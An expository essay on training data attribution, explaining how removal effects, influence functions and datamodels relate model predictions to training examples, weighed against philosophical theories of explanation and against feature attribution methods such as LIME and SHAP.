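# Explaining a Model's Predictions by Its Training Data

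## Why a prediction depends on both the input and the training data

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples led to a model's prediction. A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a patient's record or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a risk score or the next word. A training procedure, not a programmer, derives the rule for doing this from a collection of examples called the training data. Each example, or training point, usually pairs an input with its correct answer. Feature attribution, the more common way of explaining a prediction, takes the finished model as given and looks for the parts of the input that mattered, such as certain pixels or words. Researchers in training data attribution instead ask what the model would have predicted had it learned from different examples. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and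 since 2017 researchers have applied it to neural networks, the large and flexible models behind image recognition and chatbots.

In the mid-1990s a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the systems learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. But without hospital care, asthmatics are at much higher risk than other pneumonia patients.

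Suppose a doctor asks why a model gave an asthmatic patient with pneumonia a low risk of dying. The entry for asthma in the patient's record lowered the score. The doctor can confirm this by deleting the entry and running the model again, but this test does not explain why asthma lowers the score. The explanation is in the training data, where asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well.

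A repair can target either the input or the training data. Caruana and colleagues mention deleting the asthma entry from every record, retraining the model without the asthmatic patients, and changing the recorded outcomes of those patients. The last two both change the training data, but they would produce different models, because removing the asthmatics leaves the model none to learn from, while changing their outcomes teaches it that asthmatics die. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks, their most accurate models, on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they could not tell how many similar patterns the networks had learned.

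### Input, parameters and data

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook from the University of Tübingen, write a prediction in a way that gives both answers a place:

Y = Model(X; θ({z₁, …, zₙ}))

Y is the prediction, X is the input, and z₁ to zₙ are the n training points. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training sets and that turn an input into a prediction. θ is written as a function of the training points because different data would have produced different parameters. The training data are usually not present when someone uses the model, and they affect the prediction only through θ.

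Feature attribution keeps θ fixed and varies X, while training data attribution keeps X fixed and varies the training points. Mucsányi and colleagues argue for training data attribution because a bizarre prediction may come from defective training points rather than from any particular feature of the input, a possibility that is hard to rule out without looking at the data. Reading θ directly doesn't explain a neural network's prediction, because θ is a list of millions of numbers or more, and a person can inspect every one without learning why the model predicted what it did. Researchers call such a model a black box. Training points, however, are pictures, sentences and records that people can understand, and an engineer who finds a faulty one can correct it, remove it or add better ones.

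The outputs of large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots, also depend on both input and training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, from GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The input was part of the reason. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to be playful, and responses under that setting made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instruction, where nothing in the input explained the rise. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style, which tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. OpenAI also found many examples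 containing the words in the data used to train GPT-5.5. How much the reward and the examples each contributed is less clear, because the company removed the reward and filtered the examples together.

The formula is a shorthand that leaves out rewards, which are part of the training procedure and not among z₁ to zₙ. It also leaves out chance. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) warn that the design of the model, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the seed can change how much a given point matters, sometimes by a lot. A statement about the effect of one training point holds all of these fixed, even if only implicitly.

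### Three points and a line

Training is easiest to follow in a model with a single parameter, such as the line through the origin Y = wX, where the parameter is the slope w. In this example, the training data are three points: A (1, 1), B (2, 2) and C (3, 6). The first number in each pair is the input and the second is the correct answer, or label.

Training uses a loss to measure how wrong the model is. For a line, the usual loss is squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between label and prediction at each point. With w = 1, the line passes through A and B but misses C by 3, so the loss is 9. With w = 2, it passes through C but misses A by 1 and B by 2, so the loss is 5. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes, and here it equals 28w − 46. At w = 1 the gradient is −18, so a larger slope would lower the loss. At w = 2 it is +10, so the slope is already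 too large. Training moves the parameter against the gradient until the gradient is zero. This gives the least-squares fit, w = 23/14 (about 1.643), where the loss is 3.214.

Training a neural network lowers its loss in many small steps, using a gradient with one entry for each parameter. The loss usually has many low points, and the seed affects which one training reaches. The loss of the line has only one lowest point, which training reaches from any starting value, so we can calculate exact answers for this example.

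Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave the question about training data its modern form. They saw earlier work on black-box models as explaining how a fixed model makes its predictions, and they wanted to explain where the model came from. They asked what the model would predict if any given training point were absent or had slightly different values. This is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened if something had been different.

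For the line, a pocket calculator is enough to compute the predictions. The model trained on all three points predicts 3.286 at x = 2, and the table gives the prediction at the same input after each change to the data.

| Training data | Slope | Prediction at x = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 23/14 = 1.643 | 3.286 | |
| Without A | 22/13 = 1.692 | 3.385 | +0.099 |
| Without B | 19/10 = 1.900 | 3.800 | +0.514 |
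| Without C | 5/5 = 1.000 | 2.000 | −1.286 |
| C with label 5 instead of 6 | 20/14 = 1.429 | 2.857 | −0.429 |

The removal effect of a training point is the prediction of a model trained without it minus the prediction of the model trained with it. For C it is −1.286, so including C raises the prediction. C has the largest effect, even though B is the most similar to the query (both have input 2) and is the point the fitted line misses by the most (1.286, against 1.071 for C). Removing B moves the prediction less than half as far as removing C. C affects the slope more because it lies furthest from the origin.

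The last two rows of the table show the effects of different changes to the data. Someone who thinks C does not belong in the data wants to know the effect of removing it. If they instead suspect that its label was mistyped as 6 instead of 5, they want to know the effect of changing the label, which is a third as large. If the label of C were 3, the point would lie exactly on the line through A and B, and the prediction would be 2.000, just as if C were missing. In this model, removing a point has the same effect as replacing its label with the value the other points predict for it. There is no reason to expect that a person asking about a different label has that particular value in mind.

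Later definitions often keep only part of Koh and Liang's question. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes data attribution as estimating how an output would change if a training example were removed or reweighted (made to count more or less in the loss). *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that researchers commonly test or apply such estimates by reweighting and filtering data, and treats directly modifying influential examples as a separate line of work.

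Removal effects also depend on the input. At x = 4 the removal effect of C doubles to −2.571, and at x = 0 it is zero, because a line through the origin predicts zero there whatever the training data. So in this model, a training point can be called important only for a prediction at a given input. The input also affects the prediction directly. With the slope fixed at 1.643, moving from x = 2 to x = 3 raises the prediction by 1.643.

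The effect of removing a training point can be measured as a change in loss or a change in prediction. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) takes the change in loss after retraining as a natural ground truth, and compares the predictions themselves when the correct answer is unknown. The removal effect defined above is a change in prediction, so it doesn't show whether a point was helpful or harmful. For example, removing C lowers the prediction at x = 2 by 1.286. If the correct answer there is 2, the removal cuts the squared error from 1.653 to zero, so C was harmful. If the correct answer is 4, the removal raises the squared error from 0.510 to 4, so C was helpful.

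### From regression to neural networks

Statisticians were deleting data points and refitting their models decades before anyone wanted to explain a neural network. They worried about outliers, points far out of line with the rest. Hammoudeh and Lowd give an example with a handful of points scattered about the line y = 2x and a single outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2. The outlier tilts the least-squares line so far that it fits none of the data well.

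Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed measuring the influence of a data point by how far the fitted coefficients move when that point is deleted, relative to the uncertainty in the fit. He tried the measure on a dataset relating employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The year with the most effect on the fit was 1951, which Cook noted was the first full year of the Korean conflict. The strongest outlier, by the usual test of distance from the fit, was 1956, which had little effect by comparison. B and C in the three-point example differ in the same way. Cook also extended the measure to the prediction at any chosen input, which makes it closely related to the removal effect.

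A second ancestor had another purpose, which was to judge how reliable an estimate is. The jackknife does this by leaving out each observation in turn and recomputing the estimate. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, pointed out that leaving an observation out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. He instead reduced the weight slightly and took the limit as the reduction approaches zero. This replaces the deletion with a derivative, which statisticians can often compute without refitting. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, observe that statisticians had mostly used the infinitesimal jackknife to prove theorems, and they count Koh and Liang's method among its several recent relatives in machine learning. Writers differ on whom to credit. Koh and Liang cite work by Cook and Sanford Weisberg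 from the early 1980s, whereas the course notes of Rohit and Laird (2024), *Importance of training data points*, name Frank Hampel and 1974.

The obstacle to deleting points and refitting has always been the amount of computation required. Cook himself noted that, with n data points, his measure seems to require n + 1 regressions, one on the full data and one for each deletion. For linear regression he could dismiss the problem, because a little algebra is enough to calculate every deleted fit from quantities already computed for the full fit. No such algebra exists for neural networks, so leave-one-out retraining, which measures removal effects directly, requires training a new network for every point. MNIST, a standard and now relatively small collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. At an hour per network, the 60,001 training runs would take nearly seven years of computing.

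Several computers can share the retraining, and anyone who stores the networks can reuse them for every later prediction. But Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that two networks trained on identical data with different seeds can disagree about the same input, which can hide the effect of a single missing point. Averaging each retraining over many seeds reduces this problem, but more hardware only partly helps, because halving the error of an average takes about four times as many runs. Most researchers can't afford even one training run for the largest models.

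Koh and Liang called retraining the model for each removed training point "prohibitively slow" and instead used an influence function, a formula that uses derivatives of the loss at the trained model to estimate the effect of removing a point. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, as it does for the line. Neural networks do not meet this assumption, but Koh and Liang showed by experiment that the estimates could still be useful for these models.

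## When does a counterfactual about training data explain a prediction?

Suppose an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures, labels a photograph "fish". An engineer retrains the model without training image 17, keeping everything else the same, and the new model labels the photograph "dog". The engineer concludes that the original model predicted "fish" because of image 17. The engineer measured the effect of removing the image by retraining, so it contains no estimation error. Whether this effect explains the prediction depends on what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have argued about since the 1940s. Removing one image from a large training set usually has a smaller effect than in this example, shifting the scores behind the labels slightly and leaving the label unchanged.

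### Deriving a prediction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. The laws and the description must be true, and the deduction must be impossible without the laws. In their first example, a thermometer is plunged into hot water, and its mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands by more than the glass. Anyone who knew the laws of thermal expansion and the make-up of the thermometer could have predicted this. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction.

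The engineer's statement fails the test. It resembles another of their examples, a car that turned over "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. They considered this explanation incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. Likewise, nobody could predict "fish" from the presence of image 17 alone. A full derivation would also need the training algorithm, the seed and all the other images.

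The full derivation is short for the line through A, B and C. The least-squares slope is always the sum of each input times its label, divided by the sum of the squared inputs. For these three points, the slope is 23/14, so the prediction at x = 2 is 3.286. For a neural network, the derivation is the entire training run, which no person could follow.

Philosophers disagree about whether something so long can still explain. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes, and proposed that a trained network's weights could serve as the laws in Hempel's account of explanation. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas the weights are particular facts about one network. The training algorithm is a better candidate because it applies to any dataset. But a removal effect is only one consequence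 of the algorithm, and the prediction cannot be deduced from that effect.

Hempel and Oppenheim also argued that a similarity explains something only if we tacitly rely on a law. For example, learning that shooting stars are pieces of a comet does not explain why they glow unless we already know that friction produces heat and light. Engineers often try to explain a model's label for a new image by showing an influential training image that looks like it. This explanation tacitly relies on a law that the model gives the same label to images that are alike in a certain respect, which the engineers have not established.

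Deduction can also run in the wrong direction. We can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, uses this standard example to motivate causal accounts of explanation. Similarly, for the line, we can deduce that the label of C is 6 from the prediction of 3.286, the points A and B, and the input of C. But the label explains the prediction, not the reverse, because changing the label before training changes the prediction, while overwriting the prediction afterwards does not change the label.

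### Giving part of the causal history

Lewis (1986) proposed in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash, whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. These have causes of their own, such as the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. One event depends causally on another if, without the other, it would not have happened or would have been much less probable. An event's causes are all the events it depends on, directly or through a chain of other events.

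A removal effect provides this kind of information. In the opening example the label depends on image 17, so on Lewis's account naming the image at least partly explains the label. The clause about probability is useful because predictions can vary with the training seed. Suppose that 90 out of 100 networks trained with different seeds predict "fish" when image 17 is in the data, and only 30 out of 100 do when it is missing. Image 17 then made the prediction much more probable, even though some networks predict "fish" without it. If removing the image only lowers the score for "fish" from 0.93 to 0.92, the removal shows that the image affected the exact score but gives no evidence that it caused the label.

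A training image may have contributed to a prediction even if removing it would not change that prediction. For example, two near-identical images may each be enough for the label "fish", so the label stays the same when only one is removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It may be common, since *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that the outputs of generative models became harder to attribute to training data as the training sets grew. Such cases are one reason few philosophers now equate causation with simple counterfactual dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, two decades of discussion cast doubt on every simple analysis of that kind. Lewis meant his account of explanation not to depend on his own analysis of causation, so the account can survive these doubts.

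For Lewis, information about what the causal history does not contain can also be explanatory. For example, someone who learns that the photograph was not in the training data can rule out that the model memorised it.

The weakness of the account is that almost anything counts as explanatory under it. The causal history of the crash includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Similarly, nearly every training image may have some tiny effect on the score for "fish". Lewis accepted this consequence and added that not all explanatory information is equally valuable.

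### Answering what-if questions

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to what would happen under an intervention, which changes one variable without affecting the outcome by any other route. In the definition Buijsman quotes from the book, an explanation needs the actual value of some variable X and a generalization that relates changes in X to changes in the outcome Y. The generalization must give the actual outcome for the actual value of X, and must correctly give the different outcome that would follow from at least one intervention on X.

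Retraining comes close to an ideal intervention, because an engineer can remove one image from the training data and run training again. But even with the same random seed, removing an image may change the order in which the others are shuffled, and that order can also affect the prediction.

The engineer has an explanation if we take Woodward's definition literally. X is whether image 17 is in the training data, and the generalization is a two-row table in which the model predicts "fish" when trained with the image and "dog" when trained without it. Both rows are true, and the definition requires only one counterfactual case.

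Buijsman thinks a counterfactual on its own explains very little. Suppose we ask why a window broke when a baseball hit it. One answer is that it would not have broken if the ball had been slower. A better answer adds that glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed. Buijsman argues that the first answer explains the break only because it suggests the second. It may be equally true that the window would not have broken if the Earth had been much heavier, but this explains little until we realise that stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window. Even when a counterfactual suggests a generalization, people may infer the wrong one.

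Image 17 is more like the mass of the Earth than the speed of the ball. A person who learns that the label would have been "dog" without image 17 does not know what it would have been without image 18, or with a different photograph. For the line, a fuller answer is that the prediction at x = 2 is (5 + 3y)/7 when C has label y. This rule gives the actual prediction, where y is 6, and the prediction for every other label. Each unit of y adds 0.429 to the prediction. The removal effect of C, −1.286, corresponds only to the case y = 3.

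Some generalizations are also deeper than others. Buijsman borrows Woodward's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet one. "Because it was scarlet" is true, but "because it was red" is a better explanation, as it also covers the other shades of red. Explaining a model's prediction with "because of image 17" is narrow in the same way as "because it was scarlet".

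Buijsman also mentions an image classifier that relies on fingers to recognise a tench, which highlighting the parts of an image that matter to the classifier can show. Anglers prize this fish, so photographs of it almost always show someone holding one. The proportion of tench photographs that include hands is a more abstract variable than the presence of image 17, and an explanation that uses it covers many more cases. It implies that the classifier may miss a tench in a pond. Researchers could test the explanation by retraining the classifier on photographs of tench in water. Removing image 17 alone would hardly change the proportion. The asthma example is similar, because the general pattern of treatment and survival among asthmatics explains the low risk score, and any single patient's record contributes little to that pattern.

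Individual removal effects can still lead to such an explanation. An engineer who looks at the twenty most influential photographs may notice the hands in them. But the engineer has to make the generalization and test it separately.

*The Explanation Game* (Watson and Floridi, 2021) develops Woodward's idea differently, as a formal game in which players ask and answer what-if questions about a prediction and look for the best available trade-offs between accuracy, simplicity and relevance. These questions, like Buijsman's, are mostly about the input, such as whether the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been wealthier. *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* objects that both accounts aim to show how an algorithm generates an output and fall short on questions about why. At least one such question, why the model has the parameters it has, can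 be answered from the training data but not from the input.

Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and ask whether people understand a system, which he judges by their success in using it. Following the philosophers Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, he counts the ability to draw correct what-if inferences as one sign of success. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) turns a similar idea into a test for large language models. An AI agent, or the model itself, reads a claim about how the model's behaviour would differ in a counterfactual case and predicts whether the claim is true. The paper acknowledges that such predictions have little use in themselves, because anyone can run the counterfactual. It argues that open-ended explanations are more valuable, because they may reveal a cause that the reader had not thought of. Counterfactuals about training data are harder to run because each one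 requires training another model, so an explanation that let people predict the result would save a great deal of work.

### Why "fish" rather than "dog"?

In Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the context determines which alternatives the questioner has in mind and what kind of answer is relevant. Peter Lipton argued that an answer to "why this rather than that?" must cite a cause that makes the difference between the two. Buijsman draws on both and gives explanations a form in which one cause rather than another explains one outcome rather than another. He also repeats Lipton's point that "fish rather than not fish" is not a proper contrast.

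A removal effect always contrasts two causes, training with the image and training without it. The contrast between outcomes is easier to leave out. Suppose a classifier scores each label and predicts the one with the highest score. The following numbers are invented, and the other labels score far lower.

| Training data | Score for "fish" | Score for "dog" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 2.0 | 1.7 | fish |
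| Without image 23 | 1.5 | 1.2 | fish |
| Without image 41 | 1.8 | 1.9 | dog |

Image 23 has the larger effect on the score for "fish", so it would rank first by that measure. But it raises the score for "dog" by the same amount, perhaps because it shows an animal on a plain background, so it doesn't affect which label the model predicts. Image 41 has less than half the effect on the score for "fish", yet it explains why the model predicted "fish" rather than "dog".

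Researchers often measure how removing training examples changes the loss instead. For a classifier, the usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it compares "fish" with all the other labels together, which is the contrast that Lipton rejected. Anyone who wants to know why the model did not predict "dog" should measure the change in the difference between the "fish" and "dog" scores. Both changes are equally easy to measure by retraining.

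Showing a training image without any contrast can mislead people. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) imagine a model that sorts animals into carnivores and non-carnivores. It correctly labels a cat a carnivore, and the explanation is a training image of a tiger. A viewer may conclude that the model has generalized from tigers to cats. If the model instead mislabels a lion as a non-carnivore and the explanation is the same tiger, the viewer may take the tiger as a comparison and wonder why the model treats the two animals differently. The effect of removing the tiger image from the training data would settle which reading is correct, but the explanation doesn't include it.

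### The data as a distant cause

If the engineer deletes image 17, or even the whole dataset, after training, the model will still label the photograph "fish". The photograph and the parameters together determine the output, so a critic could conclude that they explain the prediction and that the data are only background.

However, leaving an image out of training changes what the model learns, while deleting its file afterwards does not. In Lewis's example, the driver's upbringing is among the causes of the crash, even though nothing done to the driver's childhood home on the day of the crash would prevent it. Lewis also pointed out that if a set of conditions at one time is enough to bring about an event, other sets at other times are also enough. For a prediction, the photograph and the parameters are one such set. The photograph, the training data, the algorithm and the seed are an earlier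 one, and neither set is more properly the cause than the other.

The critic is right about predictions: a person who only wants to know what the model will predict next can use the slope and ignore its origin. Different datasets can produce the same parameters. For example, the line has a slope of 1 both when C is missing and when its label is 3. But the slope alone can't explain why it is 1.643 and not 1, and Koh and Liang's question about where a model came from is of this second type.

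If distant causes count, though, there is no obvious reason to stop at the dataset, and a removal effect can trace a prediction back only as far as a record. Retraining without the asthmatic patients could show that their records lowered the risk score, but not why those patients survived. Caruana and colleagues needed medical knowledge to explain their survival, and that explanation makes the rule look dangerous instead of merely odd.

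### How the model processed the input

When a training picture of a tiger influences a model to label a cat a carnivore, the model may have learned that members of the cat family eat meat, or that striped animals do. Knowing about the influence does not tell us which. Jacovi and colleagues consider this the main gap in explanations based on influence functions. People fill it with a guess, and a wrong guess leads them to expect the wrong behaviour later. If the model relies on stripes, for example, it may label a zebra a carnivore.

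Páez takes a similar example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student who has never heard of the greenhouse effect may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming without understanding why. Philosophers who think that explaining means describing a mechanism would say the engineer is in the same position. Their view is one of the three accounts, along with Woodward's, that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* focuses on.

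Páez himself denies that such accounts apply to neural networks. Wesley Salmon's version requires physical processes that interact, like colliding particles, whereas the units of a network pass on numbers. Páez finds the counterfactual accounts of Lewis and Woodward more natural here because they do not depend on physical mechanisms. Buijsman's chapter *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* notes that most philosophers writing on the subject set aside the mathematical nature of these models. The slope of the line depends on the label of C much as a sum depends on its terms, so the same issue arises for training data. But we can ask what would have happened with another label whether or not we call the dependence causal.

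Páez's argument does not remove the gap, because we can want to know which features a network computes without believing that its numbers collide. A better reply is that a shallow explanation is still an explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a car that accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal. This explanation is true and helps anyone who wants to control the car, although it leaves out the engine. "Because of image 17" is an equally shallow explanation of a prediction.

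More counterfactuals can make the explanation deeper. The researcher could retrain the model without any striped animals, then without any cats, and see which change affects the label. Showing the existing model a zebra would take much less computation. Jacovi and colleagues recommend that people test their guesses on new cases like these and revise them.

### Causes and reasons

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish explaining how a behaviour came about from justifying it as correct, and they address only the former. A patient who asks why her predicted risk of dying is low may want the justification, but removal effects only explain how the prediction came about. The records of the asthmatic patients explain the low risk score, even though the score was dangerously wrong.

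Still, past cases can be reasons for a conclusion, as when doctors cite earlier patients or lawyers cite precedents. A training example could justify a prediction if it had the right label and resembled the new case in the respects that matter, but an example can have a large removal effect without meeting either condition. An example can even work against a case that it should support. Koh and Liang studied a simple model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and found correctly labelled training images of 7s that made the model less confident that a test image of a 7 was a 7.

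Knowing how a model was trained can also give people a more general reason to believe its predictions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares a black-box model to an oracle that gives prophecies without explanations. We might believe the oracle because it has usually been right, or because we know something about how it learned. The paper calls these reasons extrinsic because they don't concern the prediction's subject matter. It argues that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside networks, should want reasons based on the subject matter itself.

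Training data are more useful for finding bad reasons behind a model's predictions than for providing good ones. Watson and Floridi describe an image classifier for farm animals that made no mistakes on its training data but mislabelled every horse in a later test. All of the horse pictures in the training data, and none of the others, had a small watermark, and the model had learned to identify horses by it. Removing any one of those pictures would probably have changed little, because the rest had the same watermark. But a person who looked at several of them together could have noticed it and had reason to distrust the model, even without a complete explanation of any prediction.

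### A few causes out of millions

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Mucsányi and colleagues summarise its findings in their textbook. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean "Why didn't she leave it closed?", "Why didn't she open the window instead?" or "Why didn't Michael open it?" When people explain something, they pick one or two of its many causes to suit the listener, and adjust the explanation as the conversation goes on.

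A ranking of every training point by its removal effect does none of this. For MNIST it would have 60,000 entries, and for a large language model far more. Keeping only the top five makes the ranking readable, but the size of the effect is only one possible basis for selection. Lewis noted that people may instead want the most remarkable cause, the one easiest to remedy, the one that deserves the blame, or the least obvious one. An engineer cleaning a dataset wants to find wrong labels, and may have no interest in a correctly labelled image with a larger effect.

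It is also hard to tell how much a short list leaves out, because removal effects are not shares of the prediction. For the line, the three effects at x = 2 add up to −0.673, while the prediction is 3.286. The effect of C is 39% of the prediction in size, but this does not mean C accounts for 39% of the prediction.

Grouping the training points would help more. "The model learned from photographs of people holding fish" is a single cause that a listener can understand at once, even though it covers hundreds of images. An engineer can measure its effect by removing the whole group. But someone has to think of the group first, and measuring the effect of each image doesn't produce a description of it. The missing contrast is easier to fix. The engineer only has to ask which alternative the listener has in mind, then measure the effect on the difference between that alternative and the actual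 prediction.

### Criteria for a good explanation

Mucsányi and colleagues derive a list of criteria from these findings and the needs of machine learning. Five of the criteria are useful for judging removal effects.

| Criterion | What a good explanation does | Do removal effects meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Identifies the true causes of the prediction | Partly: an exact effect is true, but overdetermination can hide causes |
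| Simplicity | Cites few causes | Only after someone shortens the list or groups the points |
| Generality | Covers many similar predictions | Rarely: each effect is for one point and one input |
| Relevance | Serves the purpose of the person asking | Often for repairing data, seldom for advising the subject of a decision |
| Contrast | Makes the alternative clear | Always for the cause, and for the outcome if the researcher measures it |

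According to the textbook, explanations should also adapt to the listener and fit what people can understand. A photograph is easy to understand, but the effect of removing a training example is the same for every listener.

Researchers evaluate explanations mostly by their soundness. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss saliency maps, which show how much a tiny change to each pixel of an input would change the output. They warn that the numbers in such a map are correct but do not necessarily give the true causes of the prediction, and they doubt that anyone would want an explanation in terms of infinitely small changes to pixels. Similarly, the effect of removing C is a fact, but it does not help a person who wants to know how a corrected label would have changed the prediction.

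The criteria also conflict. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that no explanation much simpler than the network can be perfectly sound. A complete ranking of removal effects omits less than a list of the top five, but it is useless to most readers. A statement about fish in people's hands is simple and general, but it will be wrong about some photographs.

The relevance of a counterfactual about training data depends most on who is asking. If a bank's engineer learns that a mislabelled record caused the model to refuse a loan, the engineer can correct the record and retrain the model. The applicant cannot do anything with that information, and would find it more useful to know that a higher income would have led to approval.

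## Pointing to input features and pointing to training examples compared

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining decisions with counterfactuals about the input. For example, someone refused a loan might be told, "With a higher income you would have got the loan." Ideally, the counterfactual changes the applicant's details as little as possible while still changing the outcome.

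Suppose a bank measures income and savings in units of £10,000, scores each applicant by the smaller of the two, and lends to anyone who scores at least 2. An applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 3 scores 1, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant would have got the loan with an income of 2, but extra savings alone would not have changed the decision.

Real models use many features, so someone has to decide which changes count as small. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features are measured on scales that don't convert into one another. For example, there is no obvious way to compare £5,000 more income with two more years in the same job. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals are often more informative than the single closest one.

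### Giving each feature a score

Most feature methods produce a score for every feature instead of a single suggested change. The simplest score is the gradient of the output with respect to the feature. For an image, researchers display the gradients as a heatmap called a saliency map. The bank's score has a gradient of 1 for income and 0 for savings. The gradient for savings is 0 because slightly more or less savings would not change the bank's score, even though an applicant with no savings would score zero.

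Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an even simpler case. The output of a small network rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input x:

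IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model, i is the feature, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The contributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half, so the feature gets 2 × ½ = 1, as completeness requires.

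*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simpler model that people can read. LIME switches the input's features on and off in many combinations, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to combinations close to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the features' scores.

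Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the output, then averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M! × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. For the loan, whichever feature is added second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each feature gets half the credit.

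The table gives the results of these methods for the refused applicant, with missing features set to zero. The version of LIME used here is simplified and weights all four on-off combinations equally.

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in score when one feature is set to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| LIME | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |

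Every number in the table is correct, but the methods measure different things. An applicant who wants to raise the score should look at the gradient, while one who is about to spend all their savings should look at the second row. The two effects in that row add up to twice the actual score. LIME and SHAP agree here, but the linear model that LIME fits gives this applicant 0.75 instead of 1. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for this kind of mismatch. They proved that among methods that add up feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

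The proof assumes that we have already chosen how to represent a missing feature. Integrated gradients has a similar limitation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), several sets of conditions single it out, but each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function from the loan example and call the choice between giving one feature all the credit and splitting it evenly "somewhat subjective".

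### The same techniques for training data

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers use much the same techniques to study features and training data. In both cases, they alter the features or the data and see how the model's output changes. LIME has a counterpart for training data called datamodels, in which researchers train models on many subsets of the data and fit a linear model that predicts the output based on which training points each subset included.

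| Technique | Applied to the input | Applied to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Black out part of an image | Leave-one-out retraining |
| Make a tiny change | Saliency map | Influence function |
| Fit a linear model to many removals | LIME | Datamodels |
| Average over all combinations | SHAP | Shapley values over training points |

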